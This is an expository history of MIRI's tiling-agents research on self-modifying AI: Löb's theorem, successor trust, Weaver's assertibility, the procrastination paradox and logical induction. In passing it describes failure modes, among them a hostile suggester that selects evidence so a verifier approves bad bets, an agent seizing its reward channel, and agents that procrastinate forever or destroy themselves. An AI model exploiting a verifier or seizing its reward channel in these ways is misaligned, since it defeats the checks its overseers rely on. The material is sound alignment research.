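To act on a reading of 8, A0 now has to prove "if the dial shows 8 and A0 writes (2, 6), then ∅ or G". This is a theorem of T0 alone, so A1's trust covers it. A1 also needs a premise about the sensor: A0 concludes s only when s is true. A1 can then infer, without finding out what the dial shows, that if A0 acts on a reading of 8, the dial shows 8 and the result is ∅ or G.

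In this form, however, A1 has to confirm that A0 is safe for every possible combination of readings. One dial has only three readings, but thirty on-off sensors have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and each additional sensor doubles the number. Even a small camera would produce far too many combinations for A1 to check.

A1 should be able to argue more generally that A0's sensors are accurate and its reasoning is sound, so whatever it concludes from its readings is true. The draft's central trust lemma expresses this. To state it, A1 needs a way to say that a sentence is true, for any sentence A0 might conclude. Arithmetic has no formula that picks out its own true sentences, as the logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore turn to the set theory ZF, in which a single set can represent the whole environment. They call this set τ (tau), for "territory",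 and write τ ⊨ φ for "φ is true in τ". Apart from some notation, the lemma is

A1 ⊩ (B0 → ∀φ ((τ ⊨ "A0 ⊩ φ\*") → (τ ⊨ φ)))

Here φ\* is A0's own way of writing φ, since two agents may write the same fact differently. A0 might store the 8 on the dial as the binary number 1000, for example, and A1 has to know that this stands for the dial's position. The formula means that A1 has concluded that if it builds A0, any sentence about the environment that A0 comes to believe will be true.

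The argument for the lemma follows one of A0's proofs line by line. A0's original axioms are true in τ, and so are its sensor readings, because the sensors are accurate. Each rule of inference preserves truth, so the last line of the proof is also true. The argument holds for any number of sensors, whatever their readings.

The disadvantage is that A1 now needs all of ZF, a much stronger theory than PA. To build A1, an agent A2 must trust the conclusions A1 reaches in ZF, so it must believe that ZF has a model, meaning a structure in which all of its axioms are true. ZF can't prove that it has one, because it would then prove its own consistency. A2 therefore has to reason in a stronger theory, ZF+1, while A3 needs ZF+2, and so on. Solving the problem of sensors this way brings back the ladder of theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that Fallenstein's κ construction would probably remove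 it again, but they didn't write out a proof. They also hoped that a weaker theory than ZF might be enough.

The lemma also depends on the sensors never being wrong. If A0's sensor shows 8 when the dial is at 7, A0 will write (2, 6) and lose $1000. Two sensors that disagree would be even worse. If one reports 7 and the other 8 for the same dial, A0's premises contradict each other, and every sentence follows from them, including the sentence that writing (4, 4) leads to G. An engineer would conclude from the disagreement that one of the sensors is faulty and would trust both less. To do the same, an agent needs degrees of belief, which the proof-based model lacks.

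### A bet on a coin

Suppose an agent may accept any bet with an expected value of at least $20. It is offered a bet that pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The expected value is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30, so the agent may accept. (The draft gives $25, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) If the agent then learns that the coin landed tails, the bet is worth only $10 and the agent may no longer accept it.

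The 2013 agent can safely use a suggester it doesn't trust because it acts on proofs, which are monotonic, so new facts can't invalidate them. An agent that reasons with probabilities can't safely do this, because a new fact can overturn its decision even if the original calculation contained no mistake.

For example, suppose the suggester can see how the coin has landed but the verifier can't. A hostile suggester can propose the bet only when the coin shows tails, without lying or making an error that the verifier could catch. The verifier knows only that the coin is fair, so it values the bet at $30 every time and approves it. In 100 tosses, the agent accepts about 50 bets, which it values at $1,500 in total, and receives $500.

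The verifier could try to treat the proposal as evidence. Suppose the suggester always proposes the bet when the coin is tails, and proposes it with probability q when the coin is heads. The expected value of a proposed bet is (50q + 10)/(q + 1) dollars, which reaches $20 only if q is at least 1/3. But to estimate q, the verifier would have to know how the suggester behaves, and the two-part design is meant to make that unnecessary.

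A parent A1 faces the same difficulty with its successor A0. A1 may know that A0 accepts only bets that are worth at least $20 given A0's evidence, but it can't conclude that the bets are worth that much unless it also knows that nobody has been selecting the evidence.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid the problem by requiring A0 to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. A hostile suggester then can't hide anything relevant, so A1 can license A0. But A0 would have to look at the coin before betting, so it would never gamble.

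Their formalism also has no way to use an estimate before the observation arrives. If an axiom set a probability at 0.7 and an observation later set it at 1, the agent could prove that 0.7 = 1, and from that it could prove anything. They therefore leave the quantity without a value until the agent has observed it. The draft's abstract calls this a "very crude extension" to probabilistic environments and leaves open how a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities should decide. (Much later, Demski and colleagues obtained basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.)

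### Goals that come in degrees

When outcomes differ in value, an agent needs a rule for deciding whether an action or a successor is good enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider satisficing, maximizing and meliorizing, and find problems with each.

A satisficing agent accepts anything that reaches a fixed threshold. In the draft's example, the threshold is an expected utility of 2 × 10¹⁵, and the agent finds an action that is certain to produce 10¹⁶, five times as much. It may then choose a lottery instead:

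| What the agent does | Probability | Utility | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the good action | 30% | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Does nothing | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Destroys 10¹⁶ units of value | 10% | −10¹⁶ | −1 × 10¹⁵ |

The average is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵, so the lottery is acceptable, even though it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the agent knows of an action five times better. A designer could raise the threshold to 10¹⁶ to rule out the lottery. But designers usually don't know in advance what the best available action is worth. If they set the threshold slightly too high, the agent will find nothing acceptable and sit idle.

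A maximizing agent must take the best available action, which it can identify only in very simple situations. The problem is much harder for an agent that can build successors, because the best action might be to run a program that nobody has thought of. To prove that an action is the best, the agent would have to compare it with building every such program, which would mean predicting what machines more capable than itself would achieve.

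Meliorizing doesn't require the threshold or a comparison of every option. The agent starts with a default and replaces it whenever it finds something better. In the draft's example, an agent must save humanity from an asteroid, and its default is to do nothing. The first alternative it finds is to save a thousand people immediately and then shut down. This is better than doing nothing, so the agent does it and never discovers a plan that could have saved billions.

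Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not necessarily make this mistake, because it compares each swap with continuing to search. But the comparison requires a value for the search, which depends on what the machine will find later and how it will respond. A machine that counted only the results it could guarantee would give the search a value of zero survivors and shut down after saving a thousand. A machine that had to prove that further search could not do better might reject a plan to save 99 per cent of humanity, because it could not rule out finding a perfect one. It could still be searching when the asteroid hit. A sensible choice lies somewhere between these extremes and calls for an estimate of what the search is likely to find, which brings back the difficulties with probability. Yudkowsky's verdict in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* is that Schmidhuber's criterion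 is "underspecified". (The fallback design that Fallenstein and Soares published in 2014 is also a form of meliorizing.)

### Can such a simple model be relevant?

Yudkowsky expected readers to object that real machines have limited computing power and uncertain information, and he answered with an analogy to chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and working backwards from the results. That program is very different from Deep Blue, but people who couldn't describe it would be confused about the rules of chess or the kind of calculation chess requires, and would have no hope of writing a practical program. He thought the same was probably true of self-modifying AI, though he admitted he couldn't be certain.

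A commenter whom the others called Jonah saw no reason to think that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model was more likely to be relevant than many other models of a self-improving AI. He said one could also compare such an AI to the Chinese economy, which is in some sense a powerful self-improving process, or to a chess program that keeps statistics on its own games and adjusts how it weighs positions. He granted that a paper on how to stop such a program from getting worse at chess could conceivably help with AI safety, but he would bet heavily that other activities, such as helping people reason better, were more cost-effective ways of reducing the risk.

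Jonah estimated that there might be 10¹⁰ different models of AI, all about equally likely to resemble what people eventually build. Work on any one of them would then have almost no chance of mattering. Even if the problem was important enough to justify work with such a small chance, he thought the research still had to compete with other activities, and that getting good people into positions of influence would do more.

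He preferred to wait until it was clearer what artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would look like. His best guess was that the first AGI would consist of many interacting specialized modules, like a human mind, and wouldn't have a mathematically defined utility function. He compared AI researchers to the first bridge engineers, who faced trillions of possible combinations of materials and designs. If a single experiment showed that a material was too weak for any bridge, they could discard every design that used it. He thought the space of possible AIs was also too large to explore usefully without many experiments.

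Yudkowsky replied that research isn't like guessing one correct password out of 10¹⁰. Every computer program is different, he said, but ideas from one carry over to others, so programmers don't start from scratch. He would even welcome a paper on Jonah's economic model if it showed how one economy could build another while keeping fixed the prices of the things people ultimately value.

He also argued that a precise model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can state exactly what is wrong with it. His example was AIXI, which nobody can build but which helped him describe particular failures, such as an agent seizing control of its reward channel. He hoped the tiling model would be useful in the same way, and said that a list of five important properties it lacked would be significant progress.

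The coin bet supports this part of his reply. A precise account of why an untrusted suggester is safe when the agent relies on proofs makes it easier to see why the same design fails when the agent relies on probabilities. But this shows only that the model leads to better questions about idealized agents, and those questions might have no bearing on the machines people build.

Löb's theorem applies to any agent that reasons in a theory meeting the provability conditions, whatever its hardware or goal. Jonah's count of 10¹⁰ models would matter only if results about one model didn't carry over to the others. His argument is stronger for a machine made of learned modules that never tries to prove anything about its own reasoning. It is unclear what the Löbian obstacle would be in such a machine, and the draft contains no answer.

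Yudkowsky called it "neither obvious nor certain" that solving the Löb problem would bring anyone closer to Friendly AI, and he accepted that people able to build such an AI might solve it along the way. Steinhardt thought most of the problems MIRI was studying would probably be solved that way. He also found it odd to treat self-modification as a separate subject, since a program that learns is always changing itself. But he considered the research reasonable, because a field makes progress when people with different intuitions pursue different approaches.

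The October conversation clarified where in a real system the model might apply. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system trained by statistical learning into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would if people understood the learning algorithm and the module only formed beliefs about the world, without making decisions. He wanted rigour in the parts that control the AI's decisions and its changes to itself, because an error there could permanently alter its purpose.

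On this view, most of an AI could consist of ordinary learned modules, as long as a rigorous part controlled self-modification. But Yudkowsky was pessimistic about adding such a part to a system already built without one. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", with an architecture very different from one designed for safety from the start.

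## Revisions that kept the proof rule, 2013 to 2015

For about two years after the draft appeared, researchers working on the model kept its central rule, that an agent acts only on a proof, but changed what the agent has to prove. Some changes concerned the "if ... then" in b → G, and others concerned the trust between parent and successor. Researchers also found a danger opposite to the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent that trusts its successors too much may keep leaving a job to them forever.

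### Five dollars or ten

The statement b → G is true whenever the agent does not perform b. An agent that can prove it will not perform b can therefore prove b → G, which licenses b regardless of what b would have led to. Under the 2013 rule, an agent with a sound theory never acts on such a licence. Fallenstein found in a December 2013 note that the rule is safe in this respect, but that rules that compare two actions are not.

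Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and U is the number of dollars it ends up with. Slepnev's design looks for a proof of "if I take this note, then U = n" for each note, and takes the note with the higher n. It ought to prove 5 → U = 5 and 10 → U = 10, and take the ten. But it might instead prove this pair:

- 5 → U = 5
- 10 → U = 1

The agent would then take the five. The second sentence is true because its first part, that the agent takes the ten, is false. In this situation, called the 5-and-10 problem, the theory has proved nothing false, but the agent is $5 worse off than it could have been.

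Even a sound theory can prove the second sentence, by way of Löb's theorem. Let S be the claim that both sentences in the pair are true, and suppose the agent would find a proof of S, if one exists, before any other useful proof. The theory can then prove that if S is provable, the agent will take the five and end up with $5, which makes both sentences true. This gives □S → S, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves S. Fallenstein reports that Slepnev constructed an agent with a sound theory that justifies taking the five by a self-fulfilling proof.

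A 2013 agent whose goal G is "U is at least 7" can't make this mistake. To take the five, it would have to prove 5 → U ≥ 7, which would be false if it took the five.

The problem returns for a meliorizing agent, which takes a default action unless it can prove that another is better. Suppose the default is to take the ten. The agent may switch to the five if it proves 5 → U = m and 10 → U = n, with m greater than n. The pair above meets this condition, so the agent ends up with $5, even though the default should guarantee it at least $10.

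Fallenstein's note refers to two remedies by Slepnev but doesn't work one out. In one, "playing chicken", the agent first looks for proofs that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. A sound theory then can't contain such a proof, so the agent can't get 10 → U = 1 just by proving that it will leave the ten.

This remedy makes successors hard to license. A successor that played chicken would write (4, 4) if it ever found a proof that it wouldn't. If the theory is sound, no such proof exists, and the extra clause does no harm. But a parent with the same theory can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove the theory consistent. It could license the successor only if the successor's search for these proofs had a limit low enough for the parent to check every proof within it.

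### Assertible instead of provable

Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, took part in the same December workshop. According to *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, he started from the simple suggestion that an agent should act if it has proved that an action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that it is provable, and so on. Like the draft's criterion with layers of provability, this fails when a parent doesn't know how many layers its successor used. Weaver credits Cameron Freer with another difficulty, which is that an agent might prove "φ is true or φ is provable" without being able to prove either half. Either half should permit the action, but the rule doesn't let the agent act on a proof of the "or" statement alone.

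His paper therefore introduces a new predicate, "assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Let △φ mean that φ is assertible. (Weaver writes it with a box.) His axioms include these:

- φ → △φ. Whatever is true is assertible.
- △(φ → ψ) → (△φ → △ψ). Assertibility carries over from premises to conclusions.
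- If φ(n) is assertible for every number n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible.
- If "φ or ψ" is assertible, then φ is assertible or ψ is.

Weaver leaves out △φ → φ, the converse of the first axiom, because adopting it would mean assuming that all justifications are sound, including any that relied on that assumption. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false.

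A version of the liar paradox shows why. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, the first axiom would make it assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. In Weaver's system, the argument ends there. If △L → L were also an axiom, the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible. That is what L states, so L would be both true and false.

One more axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. From this the theory can prove that every sentence it proves is assertible (□φ → △φ) by going through an arbitrary proof line by line. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the conclusion is △φ rather than φ.

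Weaver then changes the rule for acting, so that if φ licenses an action, △φ licenses it too. A machine whose assistant reports a proof of φ can now conclude △φ and act without checking the proof. If the machine has proved "φ is true or φ is provable", it can also act, because △φ follows from either half. If it has proved that every φ(n) is provable, it can conclude that "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible, which licenses the same actions as a proof of that statement would.

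Weaver proves that the new rule is safe within arithmetic if the original axioms are sound. For any false sentence of arithmetic φ, the enlarged theory then does not prove φ, △φ, △△φ, or any longer chain. Consistent axioms would not be enough, because PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, yet the enlarged version of that theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

### A licence without the goal

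Delegation is harder, because the parent has to approve all the successor's judgements in advance. Weaver numbers agents from the oldest, so M₁ builds M₂, M₂ builds M₃ and so on, and all of them use the same theory. Write △[k]G for G with k layers of assertibility in front of it. The revised licensing conditions for an action b are:

- M₁ must prove b → △[κ₁]G.
- M₂ must prove b → △[κ₂]G.

The constants κ₁, κ₂, ... have no definite values, but an axiom makes each one larger by 1 than the next, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. M₁ can now license M₂ as follows:

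1. If M₁ activates M₂, then M₂ performs some action b.
2. M₂ performs b only if the theory proves b → △[κ₂]G.
3. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, so b → △[κ₂]G is assertible.
4. M₂ does perform b, and whatever is true is assertible, so b is assertible.
5. △[κ₂]G is therefore assertible, which adds one layer and gives △[κ₁]G.

M₁ has proved what its condition requires, without using the soundness schema. But the first line is a stronger premise than the 2013 proof needed, because it requires M₂ to act. Weaver suggests this could be easy to show if M₂ could always fall back on a slow brute-force method. Otherwise, G could count an exhaustive search that finds nothing as an acceptable outcome, which would serve the same purpose as ∅.

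M₁ concludes only △[κ₁]G, and it has no rule for removing the layers to conclude that G will hold. Weaver himself observes that the axioms for assertibility are satisfied if every sentence counts as assertible. On that reading, △[κ₁]G is true even if the registers hold 4 and 4.

Only the theorem about false sentences connects △G with G. It covers arithmetic sentences with an ordinary number of layers, and Weaver assumes without proof that a similar theorem holds for the larger system the agents use. The κs can't all be ordinary numbers if the line of agents is endless. If κ₁ were 3, the next agents would have 2, 1 and 0, and there would be no number left for the fifth. Weaver proposes thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and admits that the system is nonstandard. He doubts that the problem, as usually posed, has a standard solution.

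His agents therefore share a theory and can license one another indefinitely, but their licences no longer guarantee anything about the registers. They don't quite share an action criterion either, since each has its own κ. The conditions also break his rule that △φ should license whatever φ licenses.

### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares took a different route in 2014. They started from a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the environment determines, with certain probabilities, what program the agent will be running at the next moment. Fallenstein and Soares's own agent, the one with a suggester and a fallback policy, may depart from its default action d and take another action a after an observation o only if it has proved

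EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d)

where the function EU gives the expected utility of an action after an observation. The agent doesn't have to calculate either side, only to reason from a definition of the function. Because EU has a value for every action, including those the agent will not take, a false "if" doesn't make the comparison true automatically. The model leaves open where such a function would come from.

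An agent rewriting itself under this criterion must still trust the proofs its new version will find. If the two versions share a theory, adding an axiom of trust leads to absurd results. By Löb's theorem, the theory would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new version's default, so the default would be the worst possible policy.

Fallenstein and Soares add an example that doesn't depend on the details of Löb's proof. An agent wants a certain button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, which is worth 1 and is also its default, or wait, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later with the same code. To wait, it must prove that waiting is worth at least 1. It argues as follows:

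1. If I wait, then at the next moment I will either press the button or wait again.
2. If I press it then, waiting now was worth 1.
3. If I wait again, I will have found a proof that the button will still get pressed. I trust my proofs, so it will get pressed.
4. Waiting now is therefore worth 1 in either case.

So the agent waits. At the next moment it repeats the argument and waits again, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox and cite a 2013 note on it by Yudkowsky.

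The 2013 rule also lets an agent stay idle forever, but only because ∅ is an acceptable outcome, and the agent need not believe that G will come about. The procrastinating agent, by contrast, has an incorrect proof that the button will be pressed.

If the agent reasons in ZFC, a standard set theory, it can't take the third step, because ZFC doesn't let it infer that a conclusion is true from the fact that a proof of it exists. It can't justify waiting, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that one can view the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

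Any repair of the obstacle therefore has to let an agent rely on its successor's proofs when the successor is a faster version of itself, but not when the successor would only rely on the proofs of its own successor. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, the draft's endless sequence of theories, usually called Marcello's waterfall after Herreshoff, is subject to the paradox even though the theories are consistent. Christiano's probabilistic approach is subject to a version of it as well. The κ construction avoids it, roughly because its agents can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case a button that must be pressed within κ steps must be pressed now.

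Weaver's licensing proof doesn't obviously escape. It needs M₂ to do something, and activating M₃ counts as doing something.

### Chains that have to end

Fallenstein had already told a similar story in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, with the chain running into the past. A young mathematician cites a surprising theorem. She learned it from her thesis advisor, who learned it from her own advisor, and so on through an infinite past. Each has checked that the previous one states theorems only after proving them, but none has ever proved this theorem from its subject matter.

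Fallenstein concludes that in any satisfactory solution, something must decrease along the chain of trust, so that the chain ends with someone who did the work. On the ladder of theories, the strength of the theory decreases. Weaver's simple suggestion keeps the theory equally strong throughout and decreases the number of layers instead. A theorem prover that accepts φ because another prover displays "φ, 1584" must display a number of at least 1585, so anyone who follows the chain back finds the actual proof within that many steps.

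Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that this only happens in infinite worlds. The objection has some merit, because if the button has to be pressed within ten moments, the agent can't justify waiting at the tenth. Fallenstein answered that ordinary theories such as PA and ZFC can be used to describe infinite worlds and prove things about them. A method of trust that went wrong in such a world could therefore be turned into a formal proof of a contradiction.

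The 2014 paper offers two partial solutions. One is the ladder, on which an agent that starts seven steps up can rewrite itself seven times. The other uses Fallenstein's endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. This lets an agent trust its successor's theorems if they have the form "for every time t, the condition holds at t" and a computer can check the condition at any given time. An example of such a condition is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". If such a theorem were false, the condition would fail at some time, and the successor's theory could prove this by calculation and so contradict itself. A consistent theory therefore proves no false theorems of this form.

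"The button is pressed at some time" doesn't have this form, since no finite amount of waiting refutes it. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a sum of utilities over time into this form if later utilities count for less and less. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the present moment has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the one after that 1/8 and so on. An action is at least as good as the default if its best possible total, counting every future moment as a 1, never falls below what the default has accumulated so far.

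For instance, suppose the default yields 0.4 at every moment, while the action yields 0 now and 0.6 at every later moment. After three moments, the action has earned 0.225 and can gain at most 0.125 more, so its total cannot exceed 0.35. After four moments, the default has already earned 0.375. This finite calculation shows that the action is worse. If the action yielded 0.9 instead of 0.6, its best possible total would fall towards 0.45 and never below the default's total of 0.4. An agent can use this method to justify an unlimited series of rewrites, but its trust extends only to claims of this kind.

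Fallenstein and Soares also apply their analysis to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which they describe as remaining a Gödel machine by default. To rewrite itself, it must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. But it can't prove its own theory consistent, and an inconsistent verifier might approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite beats carrying on. That conclusion is slightly too broad, because in Schmidhuber's lever example a machine that carried on would start pressing the lever later than one that switched at once, even if it found the best policy by luck.

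### Tiling in a causal graph

The 2014 model assumes that the function EU exists and that the environment behaves well enough for the proof to work. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) describes a type of environment that satisfies these assumptions. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The agent is one of the variables, or nodes, with arrows leading in from what it observes and out to what it affects. It can build a successor if one of the nodes it affects can itself become an agent.

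The graph gives a meaning to "what would happen if the agent took action a". The notation do(A := a) stands for setting the agent's node A to a, whatever the agent would have chosen, and letting the effects run their course. The agent must prove

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := d)]

which means that, after observation o, taking a has an expected utility at least as high as taking the default d. (Soares's prose asks for "more" expected utility, but the formula allows a tie.) In the example with the two notes, do(A := 10) leaves the agent with $10 even if it is certain to take the five. The spurious claim that taking the ten leads to $1 is then simply false, so a meliorizing agent with a sound theory can't use it.

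Soares lists four conditions that are together enough for the agent to license a successor. The parent must be able to prove each of them:

- **Design.** The successor either takes its own default action or takes an action that its theory has proved to be at least as good.
- **Default.** The successor's default policy is worth at least as much as the parent's default action.
- **Trust.** For every n, if the successor's theory proves φ(n), then φ(n).
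- **Control.** If the parent takes the action in question, the successor's node will certainly run the intended program.

Together they imply that the successor will do at least as well as its own default, and so at least as well as the parent's default.

Control is a strong requirement because a cosmic ray or another agent might interfere, so Soares replaces the default and control conditions with a single weaker one that takes the chance of failure into account. This version of the proof is the same as Fallenstein and Soares's, but in different notation. It treats a failed installation the way theirs treats a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment.

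His example of a suitable environment is Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots with programmable processors move and build other robots. He turns it into a causal graph with a node for every square at every time step, and nodes for each robot, its input and each tick of its processor. An agent that knows the rules can prove the control condition for itself one step later, and for any new robot it can build.

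However, no environment can guarantee the trust condition, because it concerns the two theories, which can't be the same by Löb's theorem. Soares's agents can pass on their architecture and their measure of utility, but not their theory. To continue for an unlimited number of generations, they would still need something like Fallenstein's endless sequence of theories. As in 2013, the design condition also allows a successor to add requirements of its own, because it limits which actions the successor may take without requiring any.

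### What the formalism was for by 2015

By January 2015 Fallenstein and Soares were presenting this work as one way to study Vingean reflection, the broader question of how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even when they are far more intelligent. Their report *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI announced as the fourth of six on its research agenda, reviews the proof-based agents in the hope that they "may lead to insights applicable to more realistic approaches". Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists Vingean reflection alongside decision theory and logical uncertainty. Two of the model's weak points, its treatment of choices and of probability, had therefore become separate research topics.

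The 2014 paper had given two reasons for expecting such insights. The first is that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code, so a self-improving AI would probably use it to gain high confidence in a new version. The second is that the paradoxes seem to recur outside formal proof, as the failure of Christiano's probabilistic approach suggests. This reason is weaker because it rests on few examples. A reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* asked whether a tiny chance of error in the theorem prover would make the whole argument irrelevant. The reply was that the problems might indeed disappear under probabilistic reasoning, but that there was no reason to think this overwhelmingly likely.

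MIRI held another workshop on the subject in the summer of 2015. By then, as *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* explains, the κ construction and a modified waterfall had overcome both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Hardly anyone thought these were the final answer, but it was difficult to say what was wrong with them, so the participants looked for harder tests.

In one test, an agent proves a difficult sentence φ, runs short of memory and writes φ in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once proved φ, but for the usual reason it can't infer φ itself. Weaver's simple suggestion passes this test, because an agent that will act on "provably safe" can use the entry.

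That suggestion fails another test, in which an agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself take a certain action when facing the same decision. Doing the same would save time, but the agent can't tell how many layers of provability the copy relied on. The κ agents fail too, because they trust a copy about later decisions but not about the present one. One commenter thought an agent should fail this test, because if someone told a passing agent that it was about to take a certain action, it could conclude that the action must be safe and then take it, whatever the action was. The notes now specify that the copy has reached its decision without imitating anyone.

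The last test is whether an agent can trust itself without changing its code. Many proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement would destroy themselves rather than keep running, because they can't prove that they will be safe in future. A waterfall agent avoids this by rewriting itself to use the next theory, but it has to do so every time it examines its own code. The κ agents pass because they can leave their code unchanged. Yudkowsky argued that they still don't satisfy the purpose of the test, since they trust their future selves only for being later in time, and the passage of time makes the change they would otherwise have to make themselves.

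## Tiling without the proof rule, 2016 to 2026

In the 2013 model, a design tiles only if its agents can prove their successors acceptable, but an agent that acts on probabilities may never have such a proof. From 2016, researchers mostly asked instead whether this kind of agent expects to gain anything by changing its future behavior, since an agent that expects no gain has no reason to rewrite itself.

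### Knowing one's own probabilities only roughly

The idea of replacing proof with probability is as old as the draft. At the November 2012 workshop, Christiano proposed a system that assigns probabilities even to sentences about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

Let P(φ) be the probability the system gives to φ. The system satisfies this principle for any fractions a and b:

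a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If it gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small uncertainty prevents a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "the system gives G a probability below 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be 0.5. But a system that was certain the value was exactly 0.5 would also be certain that G is false, and the contradiction would return. Christiano's system is certain only that the value is extremely close to 0.5, and it gives a probability of 0.5 to the value being just below.

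Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not yet build an agent on this. In his announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky concedes that the argument relies on a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. An agent also needs a rule for acting on its probabilities, and the two had no rule that could handle the coin bet, in which a suggester exploits evidence the verifier can't see. One critic thought MIRI had oversold the result, since people already seem able to make predictions about themselves.

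### A logical inductor that trusts its next few choices

In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that a computer can carry out, though very slowly. Like a market, it sets prices between 0 and 1 on various sentences each day, and these prices serve as the probabilities. No trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount. A trader could make such profits by exploiting a lasting pattern of errors, so these patterns eventually disappear.

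LessWrong's list of posts on tiling includes a result, dated 14 June 2018, about an agent of this kind. The agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, forever, and a utility function assigns the whole sequence a number between 0 and 1. On each turn, the agent estimates the utility of choosing 0 and of choosing 1, assuming it will make its usual choices afterwards. It chooses 0 if the estimate for 0 is at least as high as the estimate for 1, and otherwise chooses 1. Early choices settle most of the utility and later ones matter less and less, so the proof rescales the utilities to keep the differences between late choices from shrinking to nothing.

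Suppose the agent considers following another sequence of actions, B, for a fixed number of turns and then returning to its own choices. If a computer can generate B efficiently, the agent will in the long run expect its own choices to do at least as well. For one turn, this follows from the rule, because the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. For two turns, the same rule implies that after following B once, the agent would estimate its own next choice to be at least as good as B's. A logical inductor's present estimates come to match what it expects its future estimates to be, so the agent can accept that later estimate now. The proof repeats this step for each further turn.

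A parent agent in the 2013 formalism proves that whatever its successor does leads to ∅ or G. The logical inductor only expects its later choices to be no worse than B's, and the theorem doesn't bound how long it takes to form that expectation.

The proof also assumes that the agent expects as much from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action it chooses, even if its last few actions had been different. With ten such actions and two options for each, this has to hold for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories. An environment can violate the assumption by simulating the agent and punishing whichever action it takes. The agent then expects 0 from "whatever I choose" but about 0.5 from each action considered separately.

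The number of turns has to stay fixed because each additional turn brings new conditions for the agent to learn, and these may multiply faster than it learns them. The post compares this to swimming to an island that keeps receding. A swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept going would arrive, but stay on the beach for fear of giving up partway.

A more serious restriction is that the agent must be able to work out B's actions in advance. The proof fails if B responds to its surroundings or to the agent's own prices. The agent has therefore learned to trust itself only over rivals it can simulate, which leaves out most of what the Vingean principle requires. Learning is also a problem, because an agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, and rewriting its own code is likely to be one of them. An agent that forgets things can also foresee that its later judgements will rest on less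 information than it has now.

Because utility depends only on the actions, the agent can calculate what a different choice would have earned. This solves the 5-and-10 problem, but the assumption fails when the environment predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an open box with $1000 and a closed box, which contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. The logical inductor always calculates that taking both boxes would have earned $1000 more, so it takes both and finds the closed one empty.

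### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues use a decision theory designed for such predictors, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The counterfactual mugging problem shows how UDT bears on tiling. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that updates its beliefs after seeing heads will refuse, because paying can now only lose it money. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself as an agent that pays, so its design doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays because it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw the coin.

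*Understanding Trust* defines trust between agents in terms of modification: one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, the first would not prefer to modify the second. The same agent at two different decisions counts as two agents. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts itself, at earlier decisions, to make later ones. Trust depends on which modifications are available, since an agent might trust itself only because it can't make the change it would like.

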